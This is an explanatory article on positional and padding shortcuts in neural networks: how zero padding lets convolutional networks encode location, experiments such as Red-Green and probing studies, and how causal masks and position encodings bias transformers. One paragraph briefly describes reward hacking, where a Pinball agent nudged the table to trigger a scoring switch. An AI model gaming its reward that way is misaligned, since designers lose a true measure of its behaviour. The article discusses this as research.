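# Positional and padding shortcuts in neural networks

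## What a positional shortcut is

A neural network uses a positional shortcut when it bases its answer on the position or order of items, the length of the input, or the amount of padding (filler) around it, in a task its designers meant it to solve from content. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognised aeroplanes in photographs partly by the padding at the image border.

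A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. In classification, the simplest setting, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "aeroplane". An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels in a collection of examples called the training set. Researchers then measure how often the network is right on a separate collection, the test set. They usually obtain the two sets by splitting one collection at random, so the test examples are new to the network but come from the same source in the same proportions. Such examples are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If two rules give the same answer on everything this source produces, they get the same score on the test set, and researchers cannot tell from the score which rule the network follows.

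In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore separate the classes by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between location and class, so it had been using location. *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that location and shape were equally valid solutions given the training setup. People prefer shape, but nothing in the data indicated that preference.

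Position information and filler enter networks in several ways. Input padding is filler added to an image or sequence before it enters the model, to reach a required shape or length. Layer padding is a border of values, usually zeros, that a convolutional layer adds around its input so that the output stays the same size. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights across an image. Position encoding is information about the order of tokens, the words or word fragments of a text. Designers build it into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, either in the inputs or in attention, the step that combines information from different tokens.

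### Two definitions of a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. They distinguish shortcuts from two other kinds of rule that reproduce the training labels. Overfitted rules capture accidents of the particular training examples and fail even on an i.i.d. test set. The intended solution passes that test, as shortcuts do, but also works on data that differ systematically from the training data.

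Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define shortcuts more formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They start from a set of features, which may be raw pixels or attributes such as the colour of a wing. A task maps some of these features (the input features) to others (the target features). The relevant input features are those that serve to solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between a target feature and any other input feature is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

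The running example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's appearance but uses the background instead. The correlation between bird type and background is "world-induced", since waterbirds really do spend more time on water. If a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation would be "sampling-induced", an accident of how someone collected the data.

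The definitions mostly cover the same cases, but they differ when a model relies only partly on a spurious correlation. Lapuschkin and colleagues judged that their network did not depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes. The network still meets Steinmann and colleagues' definition because it relied on a spurious correlation, even though it would not have failed on every aeroplane image without the border. A workable combined definition is that a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails when an incidental correlation is broken. A model may use such a rule alone or combine it with better ones.

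An older name for the phenomenon is the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

### Three conditions

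A positional shortcut is a shortcut whose cue is location, order, length or padding instead of content. For one to arise and to stay hidden, three things must hold:

1. Position information reaches the model's output.
2. Position predicts the label in the training data.
3. The test set shares that relation between position and label.

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) show that a network with a single convolutional layer and zero padding can learn to classify perfectly whether an identical patch is at the top left or the bottom right of an image. This result casts doubt on the long-held view that convolutional networks are translation invariant, meaning that moving an object within an image leaves the output unchanged. A correlation between place and label could not harm a network with this property. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional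 network could not, by design, have taken the star-and-moon shortcut.

The correlation in the training data need not be perfect. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in robot control, states the requirement as positive mutual information between the task and an irrelevant cue. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. A positional shortcut therefore requires that knowing the position makes some label more likely.

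A network can take a positional shortcut if it can read position and position correlates with the target in training, but it won't necessarily do so. Steinmann and colleagues review why networks often take shortcuts: they tend to learn whichever correlation is easier, and they favour a spurious feature when the relevant features are noisier. Padding is a cue with almost no noise. Ease of learning doesn't fully explain shortcuts, though, because the review also cites work in which networks took a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the intended rule.

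A test set does not reveal a positional shortcut if it contains the same correlation as the training set. The model will fail where that correlation no longer holds, but it may stay accurate for years if the padding in use matches the padding in training. The statement in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Clever Hans models do well on their own test sets but "will certainly fail" in the real world is therefore too strong as a general claim.

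### A worked example with brackets

Suppose the task is to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced. The string (())() is balanced, and )(() is not. The intended rule is to keep a running count that starts at zero, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket. The string is balanced if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero.

Now suppose that half of the strings in the collection are balanced and have 20 symbols, while the other half are unbalanced and have 10, padded with blanks to 20. The rule "if there is any padding, answer 'unbalanced'" scores 100% on an i.i.d. test set, as the running count does. It depends only on whether the last position is blank, so replacing every bracket with the letter x would not change its answers.

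Suppose next that all strings in the test set have 20 symbols and half of them are balanced. None contains padding, so the padding rule labels every string "balanced" and scores 50%, which is chance level. It would score 90% if nine in ten strings were balanced. If the test set inverts the training relation between length and label, so that balanced strings have 10 symbols and unbalanced ones 20, the rule scores 0%. The running count scores 100% in every case. A test set that keeps the training relation is called a matched test, and one that inverts it is called a reversed test.

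By contrast, equalising the lengths in the training set removes the reason to learn the padding rule, but it does not guarantee that the network learns the running count. Suppose the unbalanced strings are random sequences of 20 brackets. Only about 16% of them contain as many opening as closing brackets, so the network could learn a different shortcut, comparing the two totals without regard to order, and still be right about 92% of the time on an even mix of balanced and unbalanced strings.

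There are several formal definitions of a shortcut, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) observes that the field still lacks a unified one. It proposes a measure based on pairs of inputs over which two features conflict, which in this example are padding and balance. Each pair of strings scores 1 if the model gives both the same answer and 0 if it does not, minus 1 if their true labels are the same. When the strings differ in padding but agree in balance, the padding rule gives different answers although the labels agree, so its average score is −1. When they agree in padding but differ in balance, the rule gives the same answer although the labels differ, so its average is +1. The "shortcut bias" is half the difference between the two averages: (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. For the running count, both averages and the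 bias are 0. The calculation needs strings that the original collection does not contain, because padding and balance always go together there.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition that fits this case less well. It splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one, and requires the spurious feature to carry information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, and no information about the target during deployment. But a string of brackets fully determines its own label, so the padding adds no information even in training and would not count as spurious, although a network that relied only on padding would be useless on other lengths. The definition suits tasks in which the intended signal is incomplete, but many positional shortcuts arise when the signal is complete and position is simply easier to use.

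### What a positional shortcut is not

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour some positions, whatever its cause. It can exist without any correlation in the training data. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found it in untrained language models with random weights. Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions influenced the final position in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The influence was high at the beginning and the end and low in the middle.

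Chowdhury traces the pattern to two parts of the architecture. The first is the causal mask, which allows each token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens feed into the result along more paths. With the mask alone, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 at the start, 1 at the end) after H layers is (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With one layer, influence is the same at every position, but with two it is about 4.6 for a token 1% of the way in and 0.7 for one halfway. The second part is the residual connections, which carry each token's own signal past every layer unchanged and so raise the influence of the last position. Switching off the model's position encoding made almost no difference. This fits the distinction in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) between position encoding, which concerns how attention represents order, and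 position bias, which concerns how the architecture processes it.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also derive a built-in preference from masking and residual connections, though in their account position encoding also contributes. Chowdhury does not claim that influence in this sense equals accuracy at finding information, so the result establishes a predisposition but not an error rate. Because of this predisposition, we can't conclude that a model learned a shortcut just because it favours the first item; we would also need evidence about the training data.

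A legitimate location prior is a correlation between position and content that the designers are willing to let the model use. Kayhan and van Gemert note that in photographs the sky tends to be at the top and a sofa near the bottom. A program that labels every part of a street scene may reasonably use such correlations. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues show this by reversing their own example: if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Someone must therefore define the intended signal before a use of position can be called a shortcut, and for many datasets nobody has defined it precisely.

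Memorising test items is a different fault from using a shortcut. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a model may reproduce their answers without any general rule, and its score drops on new questions of the same kind. A shortcut still works on new questions if they share the pattern it relies on. In the bracket example, the padding rule would score 100% on new strings as long as balanced strings had 20 symbols and unbalanced ones 10.

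In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designer set. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that played Atari Pinball without using the flippers, nudging the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly ran over a scoring switch. The game's program did award those points, so the fault lay in what it rewarded. In the bracket example, every label is correct, and the problem is that the data are consistent with two different rules. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as the form that shortcut learning takes in agents, so the distinction between reward hacking and shortcut learning is partly a matter of terminology.

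Writers on all these subjects often use the word "cheating", often in quotation marks, but it implies no intent. Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces error, and in the bracket example a network that detects blanks has no error left to reduce. Geirhos and colleagues use Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, to argue against crediting networks with understanding on the basis of a score. The maxim is that behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process where a lower one will do, so it applies equally to crediting networks with deceit.

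## How padding tells a convolutional network where things are

On a simple account of convolutional networks, the output should not depend on where an object is. Each filter in a convolutional layer is a small grid of weights, and the layer computes how strongly the pixels at each place match it. The results form a feature map, or channel, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps. Since the weights are the same everywhere, when an object moves three pixels to the right, the values it produces in each map also move three pixels to the right. Researchers call this translation equivariance. Many classifiers then apply global pooling, which reduces each map to its average or maximum. Neither number depends on where in the map the high values are, so location should be lost.

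The account fails at the border of the image, where part of the filter has no pixels beneath it. The usual remedy is to surround the image with zeros. In 2020, two groups independently found that this padding lets a network detect location. Kayhan and van Gemert were one group, and Islam, Jia and Bruce reported the other finding in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* The footnote by Geirhos and colleagues on the star-and-moon shortcut therefore holds only for a convolutional network without border effects.

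### Unequal treatment at the border

Kayhan and van Gemert begin by counting how often a layer uses each input position. For a one-dimensional image and a filter with 2k + 1 weights, the count for position a is

C(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [i = a − j], with j running from −k to k.

Here i runs over the positions where the layer centres the filter, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. C(a) is the number of filter placements that cover position a. Away from any border, this number is 2k + 1.

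The count near the border depends on the type of convolution. Valid convolution keeps the whole filter inside the image, so the output shrinks. Same convolution puts the centre of the filter on every pixel and fills the k missing values at each end, usually with zeros. In circular padding the missing values come from the opposite edge of the image. Full convolution adds 2k values at each end, so that every weight meets every pixel and the output grows. For five pixels and a filter with three weights, the counts are:

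| Border handling | C(a) for positions 1 to 5 | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 3 |
| Same, zero padding | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 5 |
| Same, circular padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 |
| Full | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 7 |

A network can use a missing filter placement to detect location. Suppose a filter copies each pixel in a row of five one place to the right. With same convolution, a bright pixel at positions 1 to 4 reappears at positions 2 to 5, and global max pooling returns 1. A bright pixel at position 5 would move to position 6, which is outside the output, so pooling returns 0. One filter and global max pooling are therefore enough to distinguish the right-hand edge from every other position. Kayhan and van Gemert's single-layer network can tell the two patch locations apart this way.

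The zeros are also a cue because they differ from most image content. Take a row of five ones and a filter that averages each value with its two neighbours. With zero padding, the first layer outputs 2/3, 1, 1, 1, 2/3, which is lower at the ends even though the input was uniform. A second identical layer outputs 0.56, 0.89, 1, 0.89, 0.56, and a third outputs 0.48, 0.81, 0.93, 0.81, 0.48. The effect of the border spreads one pixel inward with each layer and reaches the centre after three. Because this filter is symmetric, its output shows only the distance to the nearer end. A filter that copies each pixel's left-hand neighbour outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which marks the left end.

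Padding also gives position information to convolutional diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In the mathematical model from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), each small patch of the image being generated moves towards similar patches from the training images. With zero padding, patches at a corner move only towards corner patches, and patches along an edge move only towards edge patches that overlap the padding by the same amount.

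### How far from the border location is readable

A three-pixel filter covers little of an image, but deep networks stack many of them, so the receptive field, the area that can influence one value in a late layer, is often larger than the image. To measure how far the border signal carries, Kayhan and van Gemert took 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and shrank them to 56 by 56 pixels. They pasted each photograph into the top left corner of one black square of 112 by 112 pixels and into the bottom right corner of another. Networks had to classify each square by which corner held the photograph. The researchers then added a black margin of 0 to 512 pixels around the squares to find the distance at which the networks failed.

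They compared BagNet-33, whose receptive field is limited to 33 pixels, with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have larger fields. All three could locate the photograph when it was near the border, and BagNet failed first as the margin grew. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the task still succeeded with a margin of 128 pixels. Networks for ImageNet commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, in which no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the signal covers the whole image.

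The researchers also froze the convolutional layers, so that training could not adapt them to the location task. Layers with random weights were enough for the task near the border, so the architecture alone supplies some position information. Layers already trained to classify ImageNet objects also worked farther from it, which shows that this training had extended the reach of the border signal even though it did not target location.

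### The Red-Green experiment and its correction

The corner task tests location directly. Kayhan and van Gemert also built a small dataset for a different task. Each image is a black square of 32 by 32 pixels containing a red block and a green block, each 4 by 4 pixels. In class 1 the red block is to the left of the green one, and in class 2 it is to the right. The blocks' vertical position is irrelevant to the task, but in the training images the class 1 blocks are always near the top, on average 8 pixels from the edge, and the class 2 blocks are near the bottom. The matched test keeps this arrangement, while the reversed test puts class 1 near the bottom and class 2 near the top.

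Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network of four convolutional layers with global max pooling on 2,000 images, ten times for each type of border handling. Two years later, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with both black and grey backgrounds in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*. The table shows Kayhan and van Gemert's accuracies for black and Lin and colleagues' accuracies for grey, in per cent.

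| Border handling | Black, matched | Black, reversed | Grey, matched | Grey, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 4.8 |

On black, the networks with valid convolution and ordinary zero padding relied on the height shortcut. A network that ignored both cues would score about 50% on the reversed test. A score of 0.2% means that the network relied almost entirely on height, while 8.4% allows for a small influence from the order of the colours. Full convolution gave the same result on both tests, as expected of a network that ignores height, but scored ten points lower on the matched test than the networks that used the shortcut. Choosing between the four by matched accuracy would therefore have favoured valid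 convolution, which failed almost completely on the reversed test.

Circular padding also prevented the shortcut but made the task harder, which Kayhan and van Gemert attribute to the wrapped content. When the left and right edges are joined, a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right across the joined edges.

They concluded that full convolution is insensitive to location, but the results on a grey background show that this is not true in general. Black pixels have the value zero, so zero padding blends into a black background. Around a grey image it forms a dark frame, and full convolution with zero padding scored 100% on the matched test and 4.8% on the reversed one, no better than ordinary zero padding. The row of ones shows why covering every pixel equally often is not enough. Full convolution with the averaging filter turns it into 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1, 2/3, 1/3, so the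 ends still stand out although the filter covers every pixel three times. When Lin and colleagues padded the grey images by repeating the outermost pixels, full convolution scored 97.2% on the matched test and 95.0% on the reversed one. They add that full convolution may still help with translation invariance elsewhere, and Kayhan and van Gemert measured gains on photographs.

In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues found that background colour matters when a network has no padding. They pasted small photographs in random cells of a 13 by 13 grid on a plain canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise the object. With zero padding, its accuracy was about 80% on either a black or a white canvas. Without padding, it reached 78.8% on black but only 24.9% on white. A black canvas is in effect zero padding around the picture, so the black-canvas images still supplied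 padding after it was removed from the layers.

### Sensitivity to position without a border

Lin and colleagues added a stricter check to the Red-Green experiment. They moved the two blocks step by step from the top to the bottom of the image and counted how many of 228 such sequences contained a change of prediction. A network without access to position should never change its prediction, but every network changed its prediction in at least 18% of sequences. The network using same convolution with circular padding did so in 34% of sequences on a black background, although its matched and reversed scores were identical. Equal scores on those two tests therefore do not establish translation invariance.

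Lin and colleagues attribute the changes to receptive fields that cover the whole image. Subsampling is another likely cause. In Kayhan and van Gemert's network, three of the four layers move the filter two pixels at a time, so shifting an object by one pixel changes which pixels line up with the filter. This distortion is a form of aliasing, and *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an established reason why ordinary convolutional networks are not equivariant. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that global average pooling makes VGG-type networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, much less sensitive to shifts. But a periodic pattern of sensitivity remains because the pooling windows inside the network have fixed positions.

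Aliasing is a weaker cue than padding for these shortcuts. Its effect repeats at regular intervals across the image, so a network using aliasing alone can distinguish odd pixel columns from even ones but not the top of the image from the bottom.

### Reading location from a trained network

In Red-Green, the researchers built the correlation between class and height into the data. Islam, Jia and Bruce asked whether networks trained on ordinary photographs also encode location. They froze the weights of two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, VGG16 and the much deeper ResNet-152, and used a probe, a small model trained to read a property from another network's internal activations. The probe was a single convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters and no padding of its own. Its input was feature maps from five stages of the network, scaled to the same size.

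The probe had to output a target map that was the same for every image. One target rose steadily in brightness from left to right, one from top to bottom, and one was a bright blob in the centre. Nothing in the content of a photograph predicts such a map, so the probe could succeed only if the activations carried location. The researchers trained it on 10,533 photographs and tested it on other photographs and on images that were plain black, plain white or random noise. They measured success by Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of pixels in the output with that in the target and is 1 for perfect agreement. For the left-to-right target, the results were:

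| Input to the probe | Photographs | Black | White | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 features | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| VGG16 features | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The image itself, no network | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bottom row is the control, which tests whether the probe could produce the map by itself or from regularities in photographs. The highest control value for any of the three targets was 0.13, for top-to-bottom on photographs, perhaps because the top of a photograph is often sky. The high values on blank images rule out image content as the source. A black image works here, even though black hid the zeros in Red-Green, because the layers of these networks also add learned constants to their outputs. After the first layer, the features of a black image are generally no longer zero, while the padding still is.

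Location was easier to read in later layers. The correlation for the left-to-right target was 0.10 using only VGG16's first stage and 0.66 using only its fifth. This fits a signal that moves inward from the border layer by layer. The training task also affected the result. For a VGG network trained to label every pixel by object type, a task where location is useful, the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.74 for the ImageNet version.

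To find the source of the location information, the researchers removed the padding from VGG16 without changing its weights, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They also added a frame of zeros to the input of the control probe, which has no network behind it. Its correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and to 0.40 with two. Both results suggest that the information comes from padding, but the first is weaker evidence because the weights were trained with padding, so removing it disrupts more than location information.

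In the 2021 follow-up, Islam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate small network for each type of padding. The left-to-right correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with circular padding, about 0.21 when the border repeated or mirrored nearby pixels, and 0.20 with no padding. For the central blob, the network without padding reached 0.43, slightly more than those with repeated or mirrored pixels, even though the abstract states that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". In Red-Green, a network without padding also depended almost completely on height. This is because valid convolution uses the outermost pixels least, as the C(a) counts show.

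### The pattern that padding leaves

Lin and colleagues found the probe too unstable to rank padding types. They trained each network five times, and the correlations varied more between repetitions than between types of padding. For VGG-19 with zero padding, the correlation fell from 0.52 before the network was trained to 0.14 afterward, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.14, as though training had removed location information. Because the probe must also be trained, its score partly reflects how well that training went.

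Their alternative needs no training. They collected 480 satellite images of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and cut a smaller picture out of each. They ran a network on each smaller picture twice, once with the network's usual padding and once with the real surroundings from the larger image instead. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from the padding. The difference is hard to see in a single image, but averaging its size over all the images leaves a stable pattern, which the researchers call the position-information pattern from padding. They measure its strength by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the activations.

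Training made the pattern much stronger. With zero padding, it rose from 0.07 to 1.23 in VGG-19 and from 0.09 to 0.82 in ResNet-50. In most of the networks it rose sharply within the first ten passes through the training data and slowly afterwards. The type of padding made less difference than training did. With circular padding, the pattern in VGG-19 rose from zero to 1.15. The researchers also designed a padding of random values drawn to resemble the nearby pixels, so that there would be no regular edge to detect. With this padding, the pattern in ResNet-50 still grew from 0.03 to 0.66. In most cases the pattern ended up strongest in the corners.

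These measurements show that an edge of zeros is one of several cues to location, rather than the main source that earlier work emphasized, and that training amplifies whatever difference the border makes. Lin and colleagues go further and write that networks build the pattern "purposely" to assist their learning. The measurements show that the pattern grows while accuracy improves, but not that it causes the improvement. The measure also has limits, some of which the researchers state. It cannot compare one architecture with another, and by definition it is zero for a network without padding, even one whose output depends on position.

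### How location survives global pooling

The probe and the satellite images both involve feature maps, which still have height and width. Global average pooling removes these dimensions by averaging each channel to a single number. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that the pattern of these numbers across channels still encodes location. Suppose that, because of border effects, one channel responds mainly to objects near the left edge and another mainly to objects near the right. Averaging loses the location of each response but keeps its strength, so the larger of the two numbers shows which side the object is on.

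To test this, the researchers placed small photographs in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. They gave the last convolutional layer one channel per cell and used the pooled averages directly as the output. The network was right every time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. In a second version, they randomly shuffled the pooled channels before a final layer that gave the answer. With zero padding, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%, respectively. Shuffling lowered accuracy much less when the task was to name the object instead of the cell. On the 7 by 7 grid, it fell from 82.1% to 69.9%.

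Islam and colleagues conclude that location depends on the order of the channels while object identity largely does not. Part of this difference arises because location is harder to predict on the larger grids, which have up to 49 cells, while the photographs show only 10 kinds of object. On the 3 by 3 grid, where the numbers of possible answers are similar, shuffling the channels lowered the score by 21 points for location and 9 for objects, a smaller gap than on the larger grids.

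Another experiment used DeepLabv3, a network trained to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each changed when they mirrored the image from left to right. Mirroring moves the objects but keeps them all in view, so the researchers took the channels that changed most to be those that carry location. An asymmetric filter can also respond differently to a mirrored object, but a check with mirrored filters gave a similar result. They then set the top-ranked channels to zero and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. The overlap fell from 74.0% to 64.7% with the top 500 channels off, and to 70.5% with 500 random channels off. So location information reaches the output and affects accuracy. This isn't evidence of a shortcut, because position in a street scene can be a legitimate clue to what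 a pixel shows.

### Which architectures take a planted cue

Convolutional networks get information about location indirectly, through the image border. A multilayer perceptron gets it directly because it has separate weights for each pixel, and a vision transformer usually does because it cuts the image into squares and adds a position encoding to each. These two might therefore take positional shortcuts more readily. Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared all three in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, using four standard collections of small images, including handwritten digits and photographs of animals and vehicles. They inserted a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels into every training image, at a position that depended on the class. Each classifier could then learn to identify the class from either the image's content or the patch's position.

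They measured the classifiers' reliance on the patch as the difference in accuracy between new images with the patch and the same kind of images without it. Testing without the patch removes the cue instead of making it misleading, so it is not a reversed test. All three types of classifier were nearly perfect with the patch and much less accurate without it. Accuracy fell most for transformers, less for perceptrons, and least for convolutional networks.

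This order only partly matches how directly each type of classifier receives location information. Perceptrons have it in every weight, yet they relied on the patch less than transformers did. The measure also does not account for how well each type would have learned from clean images, so a large gap may partly reflect difficulty in learning the content. Neither this paper nor the later version gives the sizes of the gaps in its text.

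The later version, by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) under the same title, adds transformers without position encoding but describes them inconsistently. According to the results section, they were much less affected and came close to convolutional networks. According to the abstract, transformers without position encoding in particular ignored the image content almost entirely. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025), has the same wording. The results section fits the mechanism better. Without position encoding, a transformer treats the squares of an image as an unordered collection, so it can detect the white patch's position only from the patch's alignment within a square and the pixels next to the patch.

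All three architectures relied more on the patch when trained with a high learning rate, which means that each training step moves the weights further. With a low rate, convolutional networks in particular kept more of the image content. According to Suhail and colleagues, a network trained with large steps quickly settles on the easiest pattern that fits the labels, while small steps leave time for other features to develop. But training for longer on the same images increased the reliance on the patch.

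## How sequence models learn position and length, including from padding

A transformer without a position encoding or causal mask treats its input as an unordered collection. For each token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of the values under these weights. None of these steps uses a token's position, so each word in "dog bites man" gets the same output as in "man bites dog". Language models get word order from a position encoding, the causal mask, or both.

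### Absolute and rotary encodings

An absolute encoding adds a different vector to the token at each position. These vectors are either computed from sine waves or learned during training. Position is therefore part of the input, and the first layer can already use it. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), GPT-style models adopted learned absolute vectors, while more recent designs often use relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens.

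The most common relative encoding in recent language models is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of components, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair rotates by 10 degrees per position, the query of token 5 rotates by 50 degrees and the key of token 3 by 30. The difference is 20 degrees, the same as for tokens 105 and 103. The attention score is a dot product, which depends on the angle between the arrows, so position affects the score the same way in both cases. Other pairs rotate by different angles per position, but the same holds for each. RoPE alone should therefore provide the distances between tokens but not their absolute positions.

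### Position from the causal mask

The causal mask alone can reveal position, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text begins with a special start token, and one component of the value vector is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. If the token at position t gives equal weight to the t tokens it can attend to, the average of this component is 1/t, which later layers can convert into a position. Neighboring positions become harder to distinguish further into the text. The average drops from 1 to 0.5 between positions 1 and 2, but by only about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. Without the mask, every token in a text of n tokens would get 1/n, which reveals the length of the text but not the token's position.

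An untrained network produces equal attention weights because, as Chowdhury points out, random queries and keys have dot products close to zero on average, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. The signal is therefore available from the first training step.

Nanda, in *Real-Time Research Recording*, tested whether a small transformer would use it. The model had no position embeddings and had to output the previous token at every position, which requires knowing which token is one place back. A two-layer model learned to re-derive the positions. Two layers fit the mechanism above, since the first can compute a position signal and the second can use it to find the previous token. Nanda describes the experiment as a small toy question, and it shows only that training can find such a solution.

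A special start token is not necessary. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, analysed a layer with no learned weights whose input vectors have length 1 and are unrelated to one another. In the second layer, the score between token i and an earlier token j is

g(i) / (h(i) h(j)), where g(i) = 2/(e + i − 1) and h(i)² = [(2e + i − 1)² + i − 1]/(e + i − 1)².

The tenth token's score is 0.07 with the first token, 0.09 with the fifth and 0.11 with the ninth. These scores differ because the tokens' vectors have different lengths after the first layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector doubles in length. Later tokens mix in unrelated vectors, so their own vectors end up shorter. When the model rescales all vectors to the same length, it shrinks the early ones most, which lowers their scores.

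Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without position encoding on 20 billion tokens of web text. The same preference for nearby tokens appeared, and the learned weights made it much stronger. In models with RoPE, they found that the mask distorts the scores, so pairs of tokens at the same distance no longer get the same score on average. They observed this in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

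In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how strongly attention depends on absolute position in RoPE models. They predicted attention from the distance between tokens alone, with one free value per distance, and then added the absolute positions as predictors. The gain in explained variance was at most 0.05 for any attention head in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.11 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.24 in Mistral-7B. Llama's average gain was about 0.012 on both Wikipedia text and random tokens, so the gain does not depend on content. Most of the effect is in the first 25 tokens.

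They trace the effect to softmax and the first token. Softmax divides by a sum over all available tokens, and under a causal mask the number of terms grows with position. The first token attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on which token it is, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference. To separate the two sources, they removed the mask and attributed the remaining effect to the first token. By this method, the mask accounts for 80% of the effect in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral over the first five positions. The split is approximate because the models were trained with the mask but run without it. It also depends on how the effect is averaged, and across layers the mask's share in Llama is only about 38%.

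### Why models favour early or late tokens

The mask also gives early tokens more influence as layers are added, as Chowdhury's formula shows. With three tokens and equal attention weights, each token contributes 1/3 to the third token's output after one layer. In the second layer, the third token averages outputs that already contain the first token, so the first token's share rises to 0.61. After three layers, the shares of the first, second and third tokens are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

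Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this happens in general for networks made only of attention layers with bounded weights. As depth grows, the first token's share approaches 1 regardless of the text. A sliding window, which lets each token attend to only a fixed number of preceding tokens, slows the process but does not stop it.

Relative encodings can instead favour nearby tokens. ALiBi does this in each layer by subtracting m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score. Wu and colleagues show that after t layers the greatest influence comes from tokens about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back. With m = 0.1, that is 95 places after 10 layers and 190 after 20. With m = 0.5, it is 15 places after 10 layers. RoPE has a similar but much weaker effect when the model relies on the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions.

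The theory was tested by training small attention-only networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query item, whose label the network had to find. The item matching the query was equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks still favoured early positions. The ALiBi and RoPE position encodings both reduced this preference, ALiBi more than RoPE.

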